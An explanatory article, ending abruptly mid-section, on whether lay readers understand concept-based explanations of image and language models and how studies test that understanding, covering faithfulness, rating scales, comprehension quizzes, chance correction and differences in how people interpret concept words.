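# Whether lay readers understand AI explanations given in human concepts, and how to test it

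## What is a concept explanation, and what does it mean to understand one?

A concept explanation accounts for an AI model's output, or describes the model's inner parts, using properties that people recognise. Two examples are "the model labelled this photo a bedroom because it contains a bed" and "the model refused this loan because of missed payments". Researchers have worked on these explanations mostly for image classifiers, whose full calculations would run to millions of numbers. They hope that familiar words will let lay readers, people with no training in machine learning and no special knowledge of the task, follow what a model computes. An explanation can still fail because the reader misreads it or because it misdescribes the model, and better wording fixes only the misreading.

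A model here is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. An image classifier takes in a photo, stored as a grid of colour values, and outputs a score for each label it can give. The label with the highest score is its prediction. Between input and output, a neural network computes layers of intermediate numbers called activations, and the small components that produce them are called units. Training adjusts the network to produce right answers, so its activations need not correspond to anything people have a name for. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023), a critique of research on explainable AI, adds a reason to doubt that they do. It argues that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other, whereas training does not require a network to communicate.

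### Where the words come from

The words therefore have to come from people, and the main forms of concept explanation differ in where researchers bring them in. The simplest form is a weighted sum. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, produced such sums for a classifier that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene. They took a probe dataset, a collection of photos in which people had already marked the beds, skies and so on. They ran the classifier on it and fitted a formula that reproduces the classifier's predictions from the marks alone:

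score for a scene = constant + the weights of all the concepts present in the photo

The fitting favours short lists, so it gives many concepts a weight of zero. It also needs no access to the activations. It finds which concepts go along with which predictions in the probe photos, so another probe dataset can give a different list. The list also may not account for everything the classifier does. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes this gap explicit by splitting a prediction into a part that named attributes account for and a remainder that depends on unnamed features.

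A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts that people choose before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first compute concept scores from an image, then compute the output from those scores alone. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another classified birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Because the output depends only on the concept scores, a radiologist can overwrite the score for bone spurs and see how the grade changes. However, the score called "bone spurs" may not track bone spurs. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen if the model predicts the concepts badly. A score can also carry information beyond what its name describes, a problem known as leakage.

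Other methods start from a finished network and search its activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the concept activation vector and a test based on it, TCAV. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" label. She collects photos of striped things and some random photos, passes both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector. The test takes each zebra photo and asks whether the zebra score would rise if its activations moved a tiny step along the arrow:

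TCAV score = zebra photos whose zebra score rises ÷ all zebra photos

A score of 0.9 therefore means that stripes push the model toward "zebra" in nine out of ten zebra photos. The score ignores the size of each push, so it does not mean that stripes make up 90% of the decision. Because any random set of photos yields some arrow, the researchers repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photos, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5.

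Problems remain despite that safeguard. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) showed that concept activation vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mix one concept with another, and depend on where the concept appears in the image. *α-TCAV* (2026) proposes a further fix for the formula's all-or-nothing counting, which can make scores vary widely.

Single units can also be given names. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions where a unit responded most strongly, the top 0.5% of its activations, with regions that people had labelled "lamp", "grass" and so on, for 1,197 concepts. The unit took the name of the best-matching concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area the two covered, which is a low threshold. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at the strongest image patches for units in an older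 scene classifier. Among units that people could describe consistently, they accepted the method's name for 71% in the last of the five layers tested and 37% in the first. Even a well-named unit may matter little to the model's predictions. Freiesleben and König point to earlier experiments in which removing a unit associated with wings from a bird classifier barely changed its predictions.

An explanation can also show a concept without naming it. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, cut photos of one class into pieces, grouped the pieces that produced similar activations, and showed each group as a concept for the reader to name. In their tests, 30 participants picked out the image that did not belong 99% of the time, but when they had to describe a group in one word, only 56% on average gave the most common word or a synonym. For one group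 of pieces, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can evidently agree on which images belong together and still disagree about what those images have in common.

The image classifiers in this work are outdated, but the forms of explanation are still current, and researchers have since combined them. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) uses a second network to find recurring components in an image model's activations, names them automatically, and then uses the named components as a bottleneck. The names still needed human review. For a model that classified birds as landbirds or waterbirds, the researchers manually sorted the five strongest concepts for each class into those about birds and those about other things.

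### The bedroom example

Ramaswamy and colleagues print a complete weighted sum for one prediction of their scene classifier, "bedroom". It has 37 concepts and begins like this:

bedroom = + 4.2 bed − 1.5 coffee-table + 1.3 sky − 1.3 sofa − 1.0 drinking-glass − 0.9 television − 0.9 sconce …

The other 30 weights run down to − 0.1 for flower. Now imagine a photo, invented for this purpose, with a bed, a window pane, a cushion, a ceiling, a curtain, a wall and a television in it, and none of the other concepts. The score adds up the seven weights:

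4.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.9 = 4.1

A reader may conclude that:

- in this formula the bed outweighs everything else, since without it the score would fall from 4.1 to −0.1;
- the television counts against "bedroom", and without it the score would be 5.0;
- among the probe photos, the classifier predicted "bedroom" more readily when a bed was present, other listed concepts being equal.

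A reader may not conclude that:

- the classifier will label this photo a bedroom. The 4.1 is not a probability, the printed formula has no constant, and every other scene has a formula of its own. In the instructions that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote for participants in a study, a photo with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course", which looks respectable until one sees that it scores 5.83 for "street";
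- painting the television out of the photo would raise the classifier's own score for "bedroom". It raises the formula's score, and nobody has tried it on the classifier;
- a concept missing from the list, say dim lighting, plays no part. The probe photos may have no label for it, or the fitting may have dropped it;
- sky makes a room a bedroom. The weight records a regularity among the probe photos and comes with no reason;
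- the classifier first detects a bed and then works out "bedroom" from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that anyone who explains the scene this way is "assuming (and hoping)" as much.

### Three things that must hold

An explanation gives a reader a true belief about the model only if the reader takes each word as the explainer intended and draws the right inference, and the words match what the model computes. Each of these conditions can fail separately. Suppose the explanation for the refused loan is "missed payments". The applicant may misread the phrase, thinking of an electricity bill she once forgot when the lender's records cover only loan instalments. Or she may know what the phrase covers but conclude that six months of punctual payment will get her the loan, which does not follow from the explanation. Or she may understand the explanation correctly and still believe something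 false, because the model in fact relied on her postcode, which is correlated with missed payments in the lender's data.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested these models as aids for telling two kinds of sparrow apart in a standard collection of bird photos. To help participants understand the labels as intended, the researchers reworded them (to "yellow eyebrow" and "plain sides", for instance) and left out attributes that people might judge differently, such as a bird's main colour.

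They also faced a problem that rewording could not fix, because the labels in that collection describe the species, not the individual photo. When Koh and colleagues used it for their bird model, they resolved noisy labels by majority vote, so if more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labeled all crows black-winged. A photo can therefore have a chest label even when a branch hides the chest. The 2026 researchers kept only photos in which every relevant part of the bird was visible. Otherwise, a participant could have been confused, with good reason, by "yellow chest" on a bird seen from behind.

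As far as a test can show, people understand a concept explanation if they know what the concept word means and draw the right inference from it. Faithfulness is how well the word fits the model. Some tests measure both at once, so if people use an explanation to predict the model's next output and get it wrong, they may have misunderstood the explanation or it may be unfaithful.

### Faithful or not, understood or not

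Crossing faithfulness with reading gives four outcomes.

| | Reader reads it correctly | Reader misreads it |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation is faithful** | True belief about the model | False belief, which better wording or teaching might prevent |
| **Explanation is unfaithful** | False belief, though the reader made no mistake | Usually a false belief, now and then a true one by luck |

A faithful explanation can surprise readers even when they read it correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for the label "basketball" in a widely used image classifier was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of 50 training photos they inspected, 48 contained a jersey, and scattered pieces of jersey on a blank background seemed to be enough to produce the label. From this well-supported explanation, a reader could sensibly conclude that the classifier might miss a game played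 in T-shirts.

People can misread an explanation even when it is faithful to the model. In a hypothetical case from Koh and colleagues, swelling is closely correlated with severe arthritis but does not cause it. A concept bottleneck model can use its swelling score to predict the arthritis grade, and an explanation that lists swelling would then be accurate. A patient who infers that reducing the swelling will improve the arthritis has mistaken a feature the model uses for a cause of the disease.

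A comprehension test cannot detect an unfaithful explanation if the reader interprets it correctly. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested a model that did not respond to the concept in question, so the correct TCAV score was 0.5. The widely used way of computing concept activation vectors could give arbitrary scores instead. A reader who concludes from a high score that the model is sensitive to the concept has interpreted the score as intended, and teaching them more about TCAV would not help because the score itself is wrong. Freiesleben and König think the danger grows when researchers choose explanations for their intuitive appeal. They distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons whether or not they were the actual ones. For example, "bed" is an excellent justification for the label "bedroom", which is partly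 why a reader is unlikely to question it.

When an explanation is unfaithful and the reader also misreads it, the two errors may add up or cancel out. Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines". If the person was right, the label is too narrow, and a reader who wrongly takes "crosswalk" to mean any striped pattern ends up closer to the truth than one who reads it correctly.

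### Why researchers expect words to beat heatmaps

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output, but the reader has to work out what it was about those parts that mattered. In the 2017 work that introduced TCAV, Kim and colleagues tested how well people do that. They trained image classifiers on photos with captions written into them, so that a network could rely on the picture or on the caption. Then 50 workers on Mechanical Turk judged from heatmaps which had mattered more. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. They never saw TCAV scores, so the result is evidence against heatmaps but doesn't show that people understand concept explanations any better.

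The case for concepts rests more on what people like. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds. Each saw mock-ups of four kinds of explanation: heatmaps, similar training photos, concepts with weights, and prototypes, which match boxed parts of the user's photo to parts of photos the model has seen. Participants preferred concepts and prototypes because both break a bird into the parts that birders talk about. Prototypes were the most popular, and 14 of the 20 named them as a favourite. The weights were less popular. One participant who works with AI asked of a weight, "Like is 1.7 good?", and four people found the concept form overwhelming or unattractive.

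These are preferences, and the researchers did not test what participants had understood. They also had no access to Merlin's models, and told participants this, so the mock-ups could not be meaningfully faithful or unfaithful. Most of the 20 participants were not lay readers, since only three had both little background in AI and little knowledge of birds. Two participants asked whether the app recognised the concepts first and then the bird, or whether a separate system produced the list of concepts afterwards. One worked with AI, and the other had at least taken an AI course or used an AI system. None of the seven participants with little AI background is recorded as asking this.

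## Which measures show that a reader has understood?

The users of the bird app said which explanations they liked, but liking an explanation does not show that someone has learned anything from it. Researchers have to test learning with questions that readers can get wrong, such as "What will the model output for this photo?", rather than ask readers how well they understand the model.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 user studies from about five years of major conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. It lists 22 studies that asked people how well they understood and 25 that tested their understanding. Only nine studies are on both lists.

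### What each measure can show

| Measure | What the reader does | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Agrees or disagrees with statements about the explanation | The reader is satisfied | Whether the reader's beliefs about the model are true |
| Naming or sorting concepts | Names a group of images or picks the odd one out | The reader recognises the concept | Whether the reader knows what the model does with it |
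| Comprehension quiz | Judges which conclusions follow | The reader draws the right conclusions from the explanation | Whether the explanation is faithful |
| Forward prediction | Says what the model will output for a new case | The reader can anticipate the model | Whether the explanation or common sense supplied the answer |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Says how the output will shift if, say, the television goes | The reader can apply the explanation to a case it does not cover | Whether a wrong answer is the reader's fault or the explanation's |
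| Identifying features | Says what the model relies on | The reader can spot a dependence, for example on a caption | Whether the reader could predict a particular output |
| Joint task | Makes a decision with the model's help | The help improves decisions | Whether understanding had anything to do with it |

The best-known rating scales are the Explanation Satisfaction Scale and the System Causability Scale. Rong and colleagues list the Explanation Satisfaction Scale under usability rather than understanding, along with a questionnaire about mental workload. That seems right. Satisfaction matters because people will not use an explanation they dislike, but a false explanation can score well if it is clear and pleasant.

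Naming and sorting tests do have right answers, but those answers are about the concept, not the model. Ghorbani and colleagues gave participants both kinds of task, and neither tested whether participants knew what the classifier did with the concept.

Answers to a comprehension quiz are checked against the explanation, while forward predictions are checked against the model's output. With the bedroom formula, a quiz could ask whether removing the television raises the formula's score, and a reader who says no has probably misread the minus sign. A prediction test would ask whether the same change raises the classifier's own score, and a reader who answers wrongly may still have read the formula correctly. Giving the same people both tests therefore helps to locate a failure. If they do well on the quiz but badly on the predictions, the explanation is probably unfaithful to the model or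 leaves too much out.

People can also know how to do something without knowing why it works. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "knowing that" from "knowing how". One of its examples is a short program that prints a song about 99 bottles. A learner may make the song start at 77 without noticing that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". Similarly, someone might use a rule of thumb to predict a classifier's outputs without being able to name the features the classifier relies on.

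Performance on a joint task is the least direct measure of comprehension, although a hospital or a court may care about it most. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys studies of people who make decisions with AI help, on tasks including predicting whether a defendant will reoffend and choosing medicine for aliens. If a person working alone is right 60% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, the person can reach 80% by copying the model without reading the explanation.

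### Do ratings follow test results?

Across the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations had positive effects on self-reported understanding but mixed effects on tested understanding. Researchers who relied on ratings alone would have approved some explanations that taught people little. This comparison is rough because most of the studies used only one kind of measure, so the two results come partly from different explanations and different people. The models in those studies are also old, though newer work on concept explanations still relies heavily on ratings.

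Cheng, Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of understanding in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), an online experiment in which 199 people used different interfaces to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Interactive interfaces improved comprehension, as did interfaces that showed the algorithm's inner workings. But participants' trust in the algorithm did not depend on the interface or on how well they understood the algorithm, so measuring trust in place of understanding would have missed the improvement.

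Ratings are an even weaker measure when readers cannot check what they are rating. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a system that answers questions such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" about the inner parts of a neural network. One version covered a network trained on photos of faces. A language model wrote the answers from stored statistics on how closely each part of the network was associated with attributes such as smiling. Nine people, whom the researchers classed as beginners, intermediates or experts, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities adapted from work on explanation satisfaction.

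Beginners rated the answers 4.29 for correctness, and experts rated them 3.63. The gap was similar for a second version, for a small classifier of animals and vehicles, which beginners rated 4.45 and experts 3.72. Raters had to judge whether the stated facts were accurate, but a beginner cannot check what dimension 63 encodes, so her rating mostly reflects whether the answer sounded right. Experts can at least notice a claim that would be odd for that type of network.

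The beginners may have been right and the experts too harsh, since the system scored above 94% in an automatic check of whether it quoted its stored statistics correctly. But beginners might also have given fluent errors a 4.29. To test for this, researchers would have to mix false answers with true ones and see whether beginners rate the false ones lower.

The raters also barely agreed with one another. Their average score for the face network was 0.066 on a standard measure of reliability, where 1 means identical ratings and values near 0 mean almost no consistent agreement. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to the experts' stricter standards, and they point out that two raters' scores were within one point of each other 78.4% of the time. But two people who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would do about as well. They would be within one point of each other in seven of the nine possible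 pairs, or 78% of the time, and would match exactly 33% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the real raters. With so little agreement and only nine raters across three levels of expertise, the gap between beginners and experts is suggestive at best. Whether or not the gap is real, the high rating from beginners is weak evidence.

### What recent concept papers ask their raters

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, presented PCBM-ReD, a method for turning an existing image model into a concept bottleneck model. They circulated a survey internally and got 39 responses, and nothing suggests that these volunteers were lay readers. Each volunteer saw ten images, each with the model's prediction and its top concepts, and rated three statements from 1 to 5:

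- the explanations are visually identifiable features;
- the explanations faithfully describe the image;
- there is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction.

A volunteer could rate the first two statements without knowing that a model was involved, because they concern only the words and the photo. "Faithfully" here means true to the image, not to the model. The third statement mentions the prediction, but the volunteers had no evidence about what caused it. In the sample survey, the model labels a photo "lorikeet" and the explanation lists "brightly colored plumage with green, blue, and red feathers". People who know lorikeets will agree that this is a good reason for the label. In Freiesleben and König's terms, they are rating a justification. A truthful report that a classifier recognises basketball by the players' jerseys might well have scored lower.

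The choice of images made it even harder to learn about the model from the ratings. Gong and colleagues used only images that the model had classified correctly, so the volunteers never saw a sensible-looking list of concepts attached to a wrong label. A language model had also scored the candidate concepts beforehand, with instructions to mark down shortcuts such as unrelated background. The volunteers therefore rated lists already selected to look reasonable. The filter did not hide any named concept that the final model was using, because that model uses only the concepts that passed.

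The survey can still catch bad concepts. Another sample explanation, for a photo of a foxglove, includes "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which nobody can see in the photo. Volunteers can rightly mark that down, which would help a developer find faults in the vocabulary. But a list of concepts with no such faults could still misdescribe the model.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, took more care over faithfulness by designing an image classifier in which the contributions of the concepts add up, by construction, to the score for each label. For example, a yellow-colour concept supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". They report that users found the classifier's concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods. This is a useful result about recognising concepts, but a reader may find the yellow concept clear and still believe that yellow alone decides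 the label. To detect that mistake, a researcher would have to ask readers how much yellow contributes, or what the classifier would do with a white school bus.

### Replacing the raters with AI models

Surveys of people are slow to repeat for every new method. In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) therefore had explanations rated by a panel of five AI models that take both images and text as input. To check the panel's ratings, they first collected votes from people, mostly students. The voters compared explanations from three concept bottleneck models published between 2023 and 2026, on photos of birds, everyday objects and scenes. For each comparison, they saw an image, its true label, two models' predictions, and up to five top concepts behind each prediction. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Three voters judged each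 of the three model pairings for each of 300 images, giving 2,700 votes.

Unlike the human voters, each member of the panel scored every explanation separately, from 1 to 9, and Karadag and colleagues added up the five scores. They used separate scores because swapping the order of two explanations changed which one the AI models preferred in 17% to 33% of direct comparisons, depending on the model. Where people had a clear preference, the panel ranked the two explanations the same way 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On images where the voters were unanimous, the figure was 83.3%. The researchers chose this panel from 21 combinations of judge and scale by comparing them on these same votes, so the 70.7% is probably a little too high.

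The human votes are an unreliable standard. All three voters agreed on only 31.4% of the comparisons, counting both kinds of tie as one answer. Three people pressing the four buttons at random would agree on about 16%.

Even perfect agreement with the voters would not show that anyone understood the models, because no voter had to answer a question about how a model works. The voters judged whether a list of concepts looked useful for an image and a label, and the panel learned no more about the models than they did. The panel's instructions include a criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", but it is worded as a test of plausibility: "Do weights reflect plausible discriminative importance?" An explanation can earn the top score of 9 only if a domain expert would find it convincing.

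A panel with those instructions could easily prefer the less faithful of two explanations. A version of the bedroom formula that kept "bed" and dropped "sky" would look better to most people, and presumably to the panel, but it would be less faithful because the actual formula gives sky a weight of +1.3. Karadag and colleagues warn that a top ranking does not prove an explanation fully faithful. They also found that the panel's ranking differs from a ranking by accuracy. On the everyday objects, for example, the most accurate of five models got the lowest explanation score. So the benchmark measures how well an explanation appeals to people like the voters, rather than how accurate the model is.

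The choice of AI rater also matters. Chouman and colleagues had two AI models rate the answers about the face network. For correctness, Claude Opus gave the answers 4.57, higher than even the beginners' rating, and GPT-5.1 gave them 3.86.

### Separating comprehension, confidence and contentment

Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, proposed measuring satisfaction separately from understanding, though they reported no results. Their 3-C framework measures comprehension, confidence and contentment. Comprehension is the gap between the information an explanation contains and the information the reader takes from it, including whether the reader knows what is missing. Confidence is how certain readers are of their understanding. Contentment is how reliable and informative they find the explanation.

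In one sample task, a lender refuses a loan because of the applicant's income of €42,000. The reader then judges the statement that increasing the monthly repayment to €400 will change the decision, choosing from "true", "false", "can't say" and "don't know". The best answer is "can't say", because the explanation does not mention repayments. A reader who did not follow the explanation might instead choose "don't know". The reader also reports how confident she is in her answer and, separately, whether the explanation was easy to interpret. Researchers can then identify readers who found the explanation easy and were confident in a wrong answer.

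Small and colleagues planned to use simple models and derive the explanations directly from them. This rules out unfaithful explanations, so a wrong answer suggests a problem with the reader or the wording. They also considered invented settings, such as treating a sick extraterrestrial, in which participants cannot rely on medical knowledge, but leaned towards real settings because people may not take an alien's fate seriously.

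### Correcting for guesses

Some right answers on any quiz are luck. Suppose a share k of readers know the answer and everyone else guesses, with a chance c of being right. The share of correct answers is then p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the usual correction:

corrected score = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If 70% of readers answer a question with four options correctly, c is 0.25 and the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60. The same 70% on a true-or-false question gives only 0.40. The Mechanical Turk workers who judged from heatmaps whether a classifier relied on the picture or the caption were right 52% of the time, which gives a corrected score of 0.04. A score well below zero over many questions suggests that readers share a misreading, such as taking minus signs for plus signs, because blind guessing would give a score close to zero.

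The correction matters when comparing studies. Lai and colleagues list several versions of the same court task. In some, participants predict whether a defendant will reoffend, while in another they choose among four bail outcomes. Random guessing would average 50% with two options and 25% with four, so a raw score of 60% is further above chance in the four-option version.

The chance rate can sometimes be disputed. With ties included, the CBX-Bench panel matched the human votes 56.9% of the time, and the researchers put chance at 34.9%. They assumed a guesser who picks at random from the 13 possible rankings of three explanations, ties allowed. For any two explanations, five of those rankings put the first ahead, five put the second ahead, and three tie them. If the human ranking is equally likely to be any of the 13, the two match with probability (25 + 25 + 9) ÷ 169, which is 34.9%. But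 people declared fairly few ties. Of the 791 comparisons on which at least two voters agreed, 619 were clear preferences, so a guesser who always picked one of the two explanations at random would match about 39% of the 791. If the comparisons used to score the panel had a similar mix, its chance-corrected score would fall from 0.34 to about 0.29.

When the concepts are familiar, readers can guess from what they already know, even if they learned nothing from the explanation. Most people would expect a photo with a bed in it to get the label "bedroom". A better value for c is therefore the score of a similar group who never saw the explanation. If that group gets 60% right and the readers get 70%, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.25.

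### Checking whether confidence is deserved

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so about 80% of the answers that a reader gives with 80% confidence should be right. A reader who answers 20 questions with 90% confidence and gets 12 right is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Confidence in particular answers is worth collecting because, unlike a general rating of one's own understanding, it can be checked against whether those answers are right.

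Calibration is useful only alongside the quiz score. Someone who tosses a coin for every true-or-false question and reports 50% confidence each time is well calibrated but has understood nothing. Readers also need to be more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which the heatmap readers were not.

People act on conclusions they feel sure of. A loan applicant who is certain that six months of on-time payments will get her the loan has little reason to ask the lender what else counts.

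## Do lay readers take the concepts to mean what was intended?

A loan applicant may draw a wrong conclusion from "missed payments" because she takes the phrase to cover more than the lender does. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies of such misunderstandings and reports that people often interpret AI explanations differently from what was intended. People differ in what they associate even with words as plain as "seal", so part of the difficulty is unrelated to AI.

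### How far people share ordinary words

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, measured these differences for ten common animals and ten American politicians. In 2019 they recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and gave each one a target, such as the finch. Participants answered questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" for all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. Each pair came up twice, and people repeated their own answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing.

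The researchers sorted participants into groups with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only when that improves its predictions of the answers enough. If everyone had the same idea of a finch and made occasional slips, the method would usually find one group. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

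Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and fell to 33% for one of the words. These figures cannot simply be the share of matching answers. If a share p of people choose the first of two options, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The groups are therefore safer evidence than the agreement figures.

A second experiment in 2021 had similar results. 1,000 people on Prolific, another online panel, said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician, and the method found 6 to 11 groups per animal. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful. Two people who disagree about that may have different ideas of seals or of gracefulness, and their answers do not show which.

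People who disagree about whether seals are graceful will still point to the same animal in a photo, so an explanation that mentions a seal may serve them equally well. Differences in how people understand a word matter when a reader has to decide whether it covers a borderline case. By that standard, "feathered" is a good concept label, while "graceful", "cluttered" and "modern" are poor ones. In a loan refusal, "unstable employment" would be a worse label than "missed payments", since some applicants would count freelance work and others only dismissals.

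People are also bad at noticing these differences. On every question, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two-thirds even for answers that hardly anyone else gave, and guessed higher only when at least 80% actually agreed. The participants were a fairly uniform group of Americans, so readers with more varied backgrounds might disagree even more often.

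Both the researcher who picks a one-word concept label and the person who reads it are prone to this overconfidence. The researcher expects others to read the word her way, and a reader who takes it differently has no reason to ask what she meant. Both will probably say the label is clear. To find the mismatch, someone would have to give them the same borderline cases and compare which ones each counts as examples of the concept.

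### Concepts shown as sets of images

Some methods show several images that share a concept instead of naming it. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested how people interpret such sets. The 33 participants, 27 of them women, came from a university participant pool in Dresden and had an average age of 29. They were novices at judging danger on railways, but the paper does not report what they knew about machine learning. Müller chose all the images and decisions by hand and presented them as an AI's. Because there was no actual model for the explanations to misdescribe, any trouble had to come from how people read them.

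In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photo of people near railway tracks and the supposed AI's decision on whether the scene was dangerous. They said whether the decision was right, then saw five snippets from other photos under the heading "Concept: This is what the AI has seen". They then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job, gave the concept a short name, and explained their rating.

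The snippets matched the photo in one of five ways. The table's examples are for a photo of someone walking on the tracks, but the figures cover all six kinds of scene in the experiment. The figures for names leave out two participants who named the original photo instead of the concept.

| Match | What the five snippets show | Mean rating of the AI | Names mentioning the relation to the tracks | Names mentioning an action |
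|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 | 93.8% | 55.6% |
| Generalisation | People on the tracks, doing various things | 54.8 | 93.8% | 36.8% |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 | 96.4% | 35.1% |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on the tracks and elsewhere | 39.9 | 87.1% | 37.1% |
| Irrelevant | People who share only an item of clothing | 31.9 | 12.1% | 30.9% |

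Participants rated generalisations below precise matches and about the same as wrong actions, with a difference of 1.8 points that was well within chance. Müller had expected generalisations to score as high as precise matches, because an AI that groups people who walk, stand and sit on the tracks has picked out what makes the scene dangerous and should cope with someone who crawls there. An AI that sees standing where the photo shows walking has made a mistake, though a minor one. Participants gave much lower ratings when the relation to the tracks was wrong.

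The names participants gave do not show that they noticed when the people in a set were doing different things. Most names for the generalisation sets mentioned the tracks and no action, as in "person on tracks", which is the right name for such a set. But participants left the action out just as often when all five people were standing. They also missed things the snippets had in common. For the irrelevant sets, only 41.9% of names mentioned a surface feature such as clothing, and some participants wrote just "person" or "man" for five people in blue jeans.

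Some participants noticed differences among the snippets but usually treated them as a fault. In explaining their ratings, they complained that concepts were too imprecise, never that they were too precise. Müller suggests they may have assumed that an AI built to find similar images should find the most similar ones possible. A reader who assumes this misunderstands the explanation, because the differences show which details the AI can ignore.

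The ratings are a weak test of understanding, though, because they also reflected whether participants agreed with the AI's decision, which they mentioned in 74.4% of their reasons. They gave the AI an average of 44 to 51 points for irrelevant concepts when they agreed with its decision, but only 33 to 41 for precise concepts when they disagreed. Equal ratings for generalisations and wrong actions might also mean that participants saw the difference and thought it unimportant, since a person on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing. The sample was small, and some of the generalisations varied the setting or the cause of the danger as well as the action. The result casts doubt on whether people recognise a useful generalisation, but it does not show that they can't.

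Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested whether better instructions help. They showed 59 people from the same university's pool a video that explicitly warned them about concepts too similar to the photo, because an AI that uses such concepts may fail on other images. The AI was again simulated, and the snippets could match the photo or vary in the person's direction, action, and distance from the tracks, and in the background. The background had no bearing on danger, so a reader who applied the warning should have preferred snippets in which it varied.

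Few participants did. Ratings averaged 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which is not a reliable difference. For 40 of the 59 participants, the two averages were within five points of each other. Another 14 preferred the same background, and 5 preferred variety. But distance changed the average rating by almost 12 points. The warning was evidently not enough, although these are again ratings, and nobody asked participants what they thought the AI relied on.

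Verbal labels might help where the warning did not. Müller suggests putting a phrase such as "being on tracks" beside the varied snippets, since a label draws attention to what different examples have in common. Neither experiment included such labels.

### Names written by a language model

A model can have tens of thousands of concepts, which is too many for people to name by hand, so researchers increasingly leave the naming to other AI models. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) warns that a generated name can sound plausible even when the evidence for it is weak. Some procedures also produce a name whatever the evidence. For each group of images that a network had discovered, *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) picked the best-scoring word from a list of 20,000 common English words, so a group would get a name even if no word on the list fit it.

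Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tested machine-written concept names on people. They work at Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B. This language model computes its outputs partly from scores for more than 33,000 named concepts. The concepts came from short descriptive tags that an AI model had attached to passages of text. The researchers grouped nearly 14 million of these tags by meaning, and a language model gave each group a name of one to six words.

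For 100 concepts from a wide range of subjects, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages tagged with the concept. They ranked the words by a measure called lift:

lift = how often the word occurs in the concept's passages ÷ how often it occurs in all passages

Suppose "leash" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about missing pets and 0.001% of the words in all passages. Its lift, the ratio of these two shares, is 200, so it would rank high on the list for missing pets.

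In the first phase, nine people saw only these lists. They wrote a name for each and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their 303 responses, 55% were a 4 or 5, 27% were a 3, and 17% were a 1 or 2, meaning the person saw little or no concept in the words. Letting people report this was useful, because otherwise they may invent a name to be helpful. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) similarly told 72 participants to write "no pattern" if they could not name a set of images.

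In the second phase, eight people rated how well various names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

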